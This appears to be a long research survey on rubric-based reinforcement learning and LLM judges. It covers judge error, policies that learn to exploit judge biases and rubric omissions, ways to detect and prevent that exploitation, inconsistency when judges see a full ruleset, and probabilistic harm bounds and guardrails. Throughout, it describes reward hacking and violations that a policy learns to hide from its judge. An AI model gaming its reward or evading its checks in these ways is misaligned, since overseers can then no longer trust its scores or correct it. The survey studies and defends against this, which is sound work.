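The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. These scores are in the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as closely, scoring just over 80 in both domains. Some of the panel's rejections, which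 covered 15–28% of new credits under the strong judge, may therefore be errors. Requiring all three models to agree gives only limited protection if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

On ordinary responses, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 on the medical labels and 74.5 on the science ones, only three to seven points below the panel models. Each training configuration ran only once, so the results don't show how much the exploitation rate would vary between runs.

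### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong medical judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The panel models also scored the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

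| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of criteria met against errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

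Longer responses contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims. When a model met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. On HealthBench, where inclusion criteria carry less of the weight (76.1%), overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the training rubrics. This fits the explanation that heavily weighting inclusion criteria lowers quality, but the prompts also differ, and nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics to test it.

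The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral either. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This may explain some of their preference for the original model. By their scores, a stronger training judge still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 on the science ones.

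### Detecting exploitation during training

The training reward doesn't reveal whether the policy is exploiting the judge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of responses that the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of responses that are correct is then p(1 − q), assuming that the judge never rejects a correct one. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%. More generally, with p rising, correctness falls whenever

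p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

They also prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted responses from the training record alone. The record, which contains the prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters, would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, because training never uses their true correctness. A monitor therefore needs another source of information about quality.

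Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap gets this information from the policy itself. The policy doesn't see the rubric during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers add the rubric to the prompt, have the policy write ten responses, and measure how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric)]

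Both log-probabilities are averages per token. If a response averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. This is a good target because even the untrained model followed the rubric well when it could see it. On the medical prompts, it earned a panel reward of 0.75, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge achieved without seeing the rubric.

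Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without a panel. In the three weak-judge medical runs with different policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward. Stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the benefit of using the gap was small in these runs.

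The gap can't detect rubric omissions, because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

A detector is easier to test if the researchers know when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known bias to a judge:

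reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the target feature, otherwise 0)

The feature is a specific word, a required format, a blessing phrase or praise for the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, because training then reinforced the feature along with response quality. The required format spread more slowly than the other features, and the model produced it only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

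The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Exploiting the bonus therefore lowered the model's performance as well as adding a sentence to each response.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and scores from a training run and looks for the step where exploitation began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while two monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent brings its own knowledge of what a good response looks like, so this result doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof. The main comparison includes only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single artificial bias, and the many overlapping biases of a real judge would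 be harder to separate.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Yu and colleagues, who also use the veto described earlier, check individual criteria with programs wherever they can. For a question about an image, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't copy or work out the answer and credit it to a response that never gave one. For criteria that no program can check, the same model judges the response, also without seeing the image. In their test data for the judge, programs could check about 61% of the criteria.

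They tested the design on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, including some that never gave a final answer and others written to fool the judge.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
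| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The version without program checks had the highest accuracy on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would have chosen it. Even the full design wrongly gave credit on 18% of the adversarial criteria, so a policy trained against it could still find many errors to exploit.

In training, the full method beat a reward based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 image benchmarks. The method differed from that reward in several other ways, so the gain can't be attributed to the program checks or the hidden information. The method suits rules about values that a program can compare, but a rule such as "do not give regulated advice" would still depend on the judge.

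In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, using the same selection for every response in a GRPO group so that the rewards stay comparable. This requires no extra calls to the judge. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much.

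When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on science rubrics, its score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Over the last 200 steps, the score averaged 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with 50% dropout. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, so stopping it near that peak would have helped more than dropout did. Dropout is more useful when the developer cannot reliably tell when the peak has passed.

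Moya and colleagues instead add true labels for some responses the judge accepted. They use these labels to correct each training update, making wrongly accepted responses less likely and correct ones more likely. In their language-model experiment, this reversed the fall in correctness. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward, and it needs labels more reliable than the judge's, which may not exist for an ambiguous rule.

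Fixing an omission in a rubric requires changing the rubric. Program checks and dropout both work with criteria someone has already written, so neither penalises a false claim that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria against specific faults, or updating the rubric during training as new faults appear, but they tested none of these. An auditor who judges the whole response could catch an uncovered false claim, but would miss it if they only checked whether the judge applied the rubric correctly.

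## Why a judge rates one rule differently inside a full ruleset

A judge can reach different verdicts on the same rule and response depending on whether it sees the rule alone or within a full ruleset. A developer with 57 rules can put them all in one prompt or ask the judge about each rule in a separate call. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* and found that judges are usually more lenient when they see the whole ruleset.

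In one test case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who won't sleep, and wants a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant gives a dose range and says that in the parent's position it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One of the rules forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the response against that rule alone, it found a violation, citing the dose and the personal recommendation. When it saw all 57 rules, it considered both again and noted that the response didn't suggest asking a paediatrician, but found no violation of any rule.

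### Measuring the inconsistency

Liao and colleagues reduced the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec to one line each, such as "Be warm" and "Do not lie", and left out the spec's ranking of them. Six judge models assessed 500 conversations. A third came from WildChat, a third from Zhang and colleagues' stress tests, and a third from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour. The judge answers "yes" if the response breaks a rule, "no" if it doesn't, or "unsure", which count as 1, 0 and ½. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation if

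verdict on the whole ruleset ≠ highest of the separate verdicts on its rules

If a judge answers "yes" for any rule on its own, it should also answer "yes" for the whole ruleset. If it answers "unsure" for at least one rule and "yes" for none, it should answer "unsure" for the whole ruleset. The researchers repeated every call five times and averaged the results. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two randomly chosen rules, and on 40–80% with all 57.

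Liao and colleagues also compared judges' verdicts on each rule alone with their verdicts on the same rule inside the full set. In the full set, the violation rate changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%), depending on the judge, and it nearly always fell. Many of the large shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". But some were on rules at the Model Spec's highest level, called root, which neither developers nor users can override. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of "No other objectives", which forbids a model from pursuing goals it wasn't given.

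The paper names three more root rules that judges treated more leniently inside the full ruleset: respecting the letter and spirit of instructions, acting within an agreed scope of autonomy, and trying to prevent imminent harm. The scope rule covers one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The evidence for the rules on scope and imminent harm is mixed, because at least one judge seems to have been significantly stricter about each of them there.

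### Where the verdict changes

The difference between judging rules one at a time and judging a full ruleset comes from the judge's verdicts on individual rules, rather than from how it combines them. Liao and colleagues required the judge to write a verdict on each rule before its verdict on the whole ruleset, all in one response. The overall verdict almost always matched the highest of these verdicts, which shows that the judges can combine verdicts correctly.

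This doesn't show that the judge reached the individual verdicts first. In the melatonin case, the summary of its reasoning concludes that there are no major violations before going through the 57 rules and marking most of them "no". A favourable overall impression may have influenced the individual verdicts, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that developers use both methods, and judges criteria separately in its main experiments to avoid such effects.

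Many training pipelines score rules one at a time and combine the verdicts into a reward. If a developer trains a model this way and then audits it with a prompt that contains the whole ruleset, the audit will probably miss violations that the training reward would have penalised. If the developer also gives the judge the whole ruleset during training, the reward may miss them too. A veto works only when the judge reports the violation, so a lenient judge can let the model sometimes break an absolute rule without penalty.

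### Are the separate verdicts too strict?

Nobody knows the correct verdicts for these conversations. The definition of inconsistency uses the highest separate verdict as the standard, but a judge that sees only one rule may be too quick to find a violation. The melatonin case is hard to settle because either verdict could be wrong. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges are unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harm such as violence.

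Taking the highest of many verdicts also accumulates false alarms, just as several vetoes do. In a hypothetical example that isn't from the paper, a judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each rule would flag 2% of responses that break no rules when given two rules, and 44% (1 − 0.99^57) when given all 57. Some growth in mismatches with ruleset size is unavoidable, because more rules give more chances for a mismatch even if the judge's two verdicts on any given rule differ equally often at every ruleset size. The rise from 10–30% to 40–80% therefore doesn't show that judges become more lenient as rulesets get longer.

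Liao and colleagues tested whether the cause was random variation between calls. They replaced the five verdicts on each rule with their median, so a rule counted as broken only if at least three of the five calls flagged it. If each call erred independently 1% of the time, this would reduce the 44% to less than 0.1%, but the inconsistency rate hardly changed.

They also separated ordinary variation from a real difference between the two methods. On average,

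inconsistency = disagreement between repeated calls + ½ Σ (f − m)²

where f is the probability of a given verdict on the whole ruleset, m is the probability that the highest separate verdict is the same, and the sum runs over the three possible verdicts. For example, suppose a judge says "yes" to the whole ruleset 20% of the time, while its highest separate verdict is "yes" 80% of the time, and it is never unsure. The two verdicts differ 68% of the time. Ordinary variation accounts for 32 points and the gap between the methods for the other 36. In the experiment, disagreement between repeated calls was low and stayed roughly constant as the ruleset grew.

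Random false alarms are therefore not the main cause. But a median can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time. If the judge always treats a dose range as medical advice, all five calls will flag it.

Accumulated false alarms can't explain the shifts on individual rules, because comparing a rule's separate verdict with its verdict in the full ruleset doesn't involve taking a maximum over rules. The judge could instead be consistently too strict when it rates each rule separately, in which case seeing the full ruleset might make it more accurate. The separate calls flagged so many conversations that this is plausible. With the prompt that requires a verdict on every rule, Gemma-4-31B was inconsistent on 72% of conversations, nearly always because it was more lenient about the whole ruleset. Its separate calls must therefore have returned at least one "yes" or "unsure" on roughly 70%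 of all conversations. Many of the conversations come from collections of difficult or strange cases, so some of those flags are surely right. But others may be wrong, because a judge that sees only "Be creative" might fail a good answer to a tax question.

Two of the published examples, both from GPT-OSS-120B, support opposite views on whether a rule is better judged alone or inside the full ruleset. In one, a student wants to bounce a laser off an aircraft to measure its altitude. The response warns against this and suggests other targets, but also explains how to align the equipment. When the judge saw only the rule against "information hazards", it found a violation partly because the advice could help with an illegal act, which a different rule covers. In the other example, a slightly drunk passenger asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the response tells her to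 do so immediately. When the judge saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it found a violation, which is the easier verdict to defend. Inside the full ruleset, it dismissed the same rule in two short sentences, saying that the response encouraged safe behaviour.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence that separate verdicts are more accurate. On its benchmark of 3,486 judgements, each on whether a response meets one criterion, judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole checklist. However, the benchmark may favour that result because it leaves out criteria on which four judges agreed after seeing the whole checklist, and its labels come from a closer look at the disputed criteria. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 85.0% of them.

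*Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found that fine-grained judging detected failures by research agents more accurately than a single overall judgement. Both results are about criteria for a particular task, whereas many of the rules in a general list of 57 won't apply to a given conversation. A judge given only one rule may treat it as applicable when it isn't.

### Reading rules in light of one another

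Lawyers would expect a rule's meaning to depend on the rules around it. Liao and colleagues quote two principles that courts use: judges should interpret a text as a whole and read its provisions so that they are compatible. The 57 rules need this kind of reading. One calls for thoroughness and another for concision, and a long answer to a hard question might break the concision rule only if the judge ignores the thoroughness rule.

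The paper replies that the law handles such interactions between rules explicitly, through the wording of statutes or a ranking such as the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. In a judge model, they happen within its reasoning, where the people who wrote the ruleset may not notice them. This contrast is slightly overstated, because courts also resolve conflicts that no statute mentions, though they give reasons. If a judge model named the rule that excused a violation, a developer could check whether that rule should take priority. In most of the paper's eleven examples, the quoted reasoning includes no such rule, and the judge usually decides that a warning or a disclaimer was enough.

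Other evidence suggests that context sometimes affects judges in ways that are hard to defend. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied lists of criteria for one response and found that changing their order could reverse a verdict, which no principle of interpretation would justify. When Qwen3-32B judged HealthBench criteria separately and together, its verdicts matched on 88.7% of criteria, but the whole list matched for only 36% of conversations. Repeating the same prompt gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

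Liao and colleagues also tested an explicit ranking by restoring the Model Spec's five levels of authority to the prompt. Inconsistency fell significantly for three judges, rose for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, and didn't change significantly for Olmo-3-32B. They then stopped counting missed violations of lower-ranked rules. Even when they counted only the 20 root rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

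A lower-ranked rule can't excuse those violations, so the test makes legitimate exceptions a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out that the judge is too strict when it rates each rule separately. A judge that consistently flagged a different 1% of conversations by mistake for each root rule could wrongly flag up to 20% of conversations in total.

### Prompting the judge to check every rule

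Without specific instructions, some judges examine only the rules that look most relevant, and others start going through the list and lose track. Liao and colleagues tried to fix this with two prompts. One encouraged the judge to consider every rule before answering, and the other required a written verdict on each. The table shows the share of conversations on which each judge was inconsistent.

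| Judge | Plain question | Encouraged to check each rule | Required to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Requiring written verdicts helped three judges and made two worse. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, encouragement reduced inconsistency by 6 points, while requiring written verdicts increased it by 6, so a developer would have to test the prompts on the judge they plan to use.

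Checking every rule could make a judge more accurate, because it can't reliably find violations of rules it doesn't check. But the experiment compares the judge's verdicts only with its own separate verdicts, so the table can't show whether accuracy improved.

### Training the judge to agree with itself

Liao and colleagues next used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B's verdict on the whole ruleset to match its separate verdicts. Before training, the model judged each rule twice in separate calls. The main reward for a whole-ruleset verdict is the estimated probability that it equals the highest separate verdict. For "yes" and "no", this gives

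reward for "yes" = 1 − Π P(separate verdict on rule i is not "yes")

reward for "no" = Π P(separate verdict on rule i is "no")

where Π multiplies the probabilities for all the rules. Suppose 112 of the 114 separate calls return "no", and two different rules each get one "yes". The estimated probability of "no" is ½ for both of those rules, so the reward is 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". If both flags were mistakes, training would still push the judge towards finding a violation.

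Smaller rewards encouraged the judge to list every rule and to make its overall verdict match that list. The judge could also become consistent by changing its verdicts on single-rule prompts, so the researchers penalized it for moving away from the original model on those prompts.

Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on conversations not used in training. The model changed 36.4% of its whole-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. Its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and Liao and colleagues observed that the model examined each rule in more depth. This may have helped it catch real violations, but they had no correct labels to check this.

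The same training also substantially reduced Qwen3-8B's inconsistency, but without improving its judgement. Afterwards, the model answered "yes", meaning a violation, for almost every conversation. Since the separate calls often flag at least one rule, a judge that nearly always reports a violation can score well on consistency. Used as a veto, this judge would give almost every response a reward of zero.

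Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the whole-ruleset verdict would be equally valid. The developer has to choose which verdict to trust, and training makes the other match it. Liao and colleagues leave open whether a more consistent judge would produce a better policy.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* also trained judges so that their joint assessments of several criteria matched their separate ones. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the share of responses whose joint and separate verdicts matched on every criterion rose from 22% to 59%. The paper reports that the method maintained agreement with GPT-4.1, its reference judge. This is evidence that the judges became more consistent without getting worse, but not that they became more accurate.

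### Rewriting the ruleset

RuleForge, also from Liao and colleagues, keeps the judge fixed and rewrites the rules. It extends He and colleagues' work on rewriting ambiguous rules one at a time. One agent writes conversations that are hard to judge under the current ruleset, and another revises the ruleset to reduce disagreement about them. The aim is to minimise

highest disagreement on any conversation + λ × departure from the original intent

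where λ sets the weight of the second term. Gemma-4-31B played both roles and also acted as the judges, using twelve different instructions for interpreting the rules. A model also graded how far each revised rule departed from the original.

The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest reward. These made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on about 4% where it had been consistent. Both rulesets contain new rules that rank the others, and the researchers included these in the separate calls as well, so the judge is given the same priorities whether it assesses one rule or all of them. This may explain part of the improvement.

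However, the two rulesets set different priorities. One ranks the rules on safety and law above all others, while the other ranks the user's explicit instructions first, ahead of the rules against providing dangerous information and encouraging self-harm. The Model Spec puts many of those safety rules at the root level, where a user can't override them. Both rulesets still received a perfect score for preserving the original intent, because the simplified rules had no ranking to preserve.

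Liao and colleagues consider both rulesets valid readings of the simplified rules, but say people should check any revision and choose the ranking. If a model provides dangerous instructions that a user explicitly asked for, a judge could consistently find a violation under one ruleset and consistently find none under the other.

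## Estimating the probability that a rule is broken

A developer can train a model to state the probability that a response or action breaks a rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a probability distinguishes a near-certain violation from a barely suspected one. The estimate has to account for uncertainty about both what the action will do and what the rule means.

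### What will happen and what the rule means

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and plans to delete a folder of old logs. One of its rules is "never delete customer data". On a narrow reading, customer data means names and addresses, and there is a 1% chance that the folder contains any. On a broad reading it also includes account numbers, and the chance that the folder contains something covered is 40%. If the narrow reading has a probability of 90%, then

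P(violation) = Σ P(reading) × P(violation | reading) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049

Opening the folder removes the uncertainty about what will happen. If it holds account numbers but no names or addresses, the probability of a violation rises to 10%, all of it due to uncertainty about what the rule means. Further inspection won't change that probability, but whoever wrote the rule could resolve the uncertainty with one answer. The user can't tell from a single figure of 4.9% whether the agent should look in the folder or ask about the rule.

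The two kinds of uncertainty also need different evidence for calibration. Someone can check a factual question, such as what a deleted folder contained. When the uncertainty is about what the rule means, a 10% probability for the broad reading is calibrated if the person with authority over the rule chooses that reading in one in ten such cases. If nobody decides, there is no outcome to score. In practice, the labels often come from a judge model, which can make mistakes about both the facts and the rule's meaning.

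### What a fallible judge teaches

The derivation below is original, not taken from a paper. Suppose a response satisfies the rule with probability s. The judge passes a fraction a of violations and fails a fraction b of compliant responses. The chance that it passes this response is

r = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score uses the judge's verdict as the outcome, the model does best by stating r, not s.

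Suppose the model follows the rule in 70% of its responses (s = 0.7), and the judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses (b = 0.05) and misses 30% of violations (a = 0.30). The best stated probability r is then 0.665 + 0.09 = 0.755. If the policy learns which violations the judge misses and a rises to 0.60, the best stated probability rises to 0.845, although compliance is still 70%. The model stays perfectly calibrated against the judge's verdicts, and its average Brier score, r(1 − r), improves from 0.185 to 0.131.

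A developer who knows a and b can recover the true probability:

s = (r − a)/(1 − a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same formula to correct a judge's overall pass rate. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps using the old value of a.

| | a = 0.30 | a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of compliance | 70% | 70% |
| Best stated probability | 75.5% | 84.5% |
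| Corrected with the current a | 70% | 70% |
| Corrected with a = 0.30 | 70% | 83.8% |

If a and b are the same for every response and add up to less than 1, the judge's errors distort calibration but don't change how responses are ranked, because r rises with s. But judges miss some violations more often than others. If a response has a 50% chance of compliance and is written in a style where the judge passes 90% of violations, its best stated probability is 0.925. That is higher than the 0.755 for the response with a 70% chance of compliance, and no single correction applied to both can restore their order.

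### Why the error rates drift

Training can raise a and lower b, as the experiments with exploitable judges showed. A judge's error rates can also differ sharply depending on which model's answers it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one at chance. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong, the value was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. On maths questions, the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. These labels concern correctness, not rules, but they show why a developer can't safely measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them on another. A policy late in training may differ just as much from the one its developer started with.

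The correction also magnifies other errors, because it divides by 1 − a − b. In the example, an error of one percentage point in r shifts the corrected estimate by 1.5 points when a is 0.30 and by 2.9 points when a is 0.60. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the judge was more accurate on one model than on the other, and correcting both with the same error rates made the comparison worse than no correction.

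A developer can apply the correction to the training labels by replacing each verdict c (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with (c − a)/(1 − a − b). At a = 0.30, a pass becomes 1.08 and a fail becomes −0.46, and the labels average exactly s. At a = 0.60, they become 1.14 and −1.71, so each label is much noisier. Researchers call this a backward correction when they apply it to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that it still worked well when the assumed error rates were too low but deteriorated when they were too high. The alternative forward correction needs only b and was less sensitive to a wrong value.

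Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when wrong labels followed the model's own errors, even with the true error rates supplied. They also note that nobody has tested either correction against violations that a policy can learn to hide from the judge, which raise *a* in the example. The safest approach is to keep measuring *a* and *b* on fresh responses from the current policy, using labels from people who can apply the rule reliably.

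### A cautious bound over several theories

Averaging over readings gave the folder example a risk of 4.9%, but the real risk is 40% if the broad reading is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a number that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the members are equally credible and nobody knows who is right, the highest risk any of them predicts is a safe upper bound.

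Real theories differ in credibility, so the method weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor is the prior, which is the theory's probability before any data, and the result is the theory's posterior. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action violates the safety specification. A theory can include an interpretation of the specification, so the posterior covers uncertainty about what the specification means as well as uncertainty about the world.

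The method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main bound is then

P(violation | true theory) ≤ highest P(violation | theory) among the theories kept

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every action at every step. The system rejects an action when the right-hand side exceeds a chosen threshold.

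The two readings of "customer data" can be treated as two theories, for example with a posterior of 0.9 and a risk of 1% for the narrow reading, and a posterior of 0.1 and a risk of 40% for the broad one. With α = 0.05, the method keeps both, because 0.1 is more than 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1). The bound is the higher risk, 40%, so a threshold of 5% blocks the deletion, although the average risk of 4.9% would have allowed it. With α = 0.2, the method drops the broad reading, the bound is 1% and the deletion goes ahead. If each reading had a prior of 50%, α = 0.05 would give a guarantee of just under 90%. A 99% guarantee would need an α below 0.005.

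The proof assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one, with a prior above zero. The paper also has a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. That bound uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, and holds once there is enough data, though the paper doesn't say how much. It also requires every theory to predict different observations, so it may not apply to two readings of a rule that agree on every observable fact. The main bound still applies to them, but if no data bear on the rule's meaning, the posterior stays at 90% to 10% and the system keeps blocking the deletion until someone clarifies the rule.

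A similar problem arises when the data come from a judge. One theory might predict when the rule is broken, and another when the judge records it as broken. The data can't distinguish the two theories while the judge is always right, but after its first mistake the second theory fits the records better. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small α keeps both theories under consideration until the first recording failure. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, the system could then avoid tampering in the first place. But an ordinary judge model makes mistakes from the start, so this protection requires much more reliable records than such a judge provides.

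### Testing the bound on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines each arm's average payout, so there are 1,024 possible vectors. The agent knows each arm's features and updates its beliefs about the hidden vector after every payout. It prefers high payouts, but the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a fixed limit. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

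When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and payouts low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes had both more explosions and lower payouts than that one. The experiment confirms that the bound can be cautious, but gives little reason to prefer it to the average at a useful level of caution.

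Another guardrail used the true risk of each action, which no real system could know. Explosions were still common when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If all 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The threshold for each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk the developer will accept for the whole task.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

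A model that estimates violations might learn to give estimates that bring about some outcome. For example, if training rewarded a guardrail for the number of tasks the agent completes, the guardrail would earn more reward by understating risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training process meant to remove such incentives. The predictor is part of Scientist AI, a project of the research organisation LawZero.

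The first requirement is that each record in the dataset be either a fact, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof, or a statement by a named source. If an agent's log contains the sentence "the user approved the deletion", the dataset records that the agent wrote this. Whether the user approved is a separate, unobserved variable, and training requires the predictor to give it a probability. The aim is to predict what is true instead of imitating what people or agents say.

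The training loss must have a single minimum, at the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. The developer also must not reward or select a version of the predictor based on what happens when people use its answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on deployment results. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and observations made after deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run.

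The predictor can answer directly or use an explainer, a second model that proposes relevant unobserved statements, such as "the folder contains account numbers" in the folder example. With an explainer, the predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of a violation given each statement, then averages the violation probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its statement.

A guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the guardrail withholds it. Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare harms. A rise in p from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the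 second. The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may be false if someone is asking for urgent medical help.

A second threshold limits the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment, because many answers can each pass the guardrail and still add up to a serious risk. Bengio and colleagues say a developer has to check or assume that the ideal predictor would stay within this limit. One option is to divide the limit among the answers.

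### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed the limit for the whole deployment. It bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and the proof then takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are in fact small.

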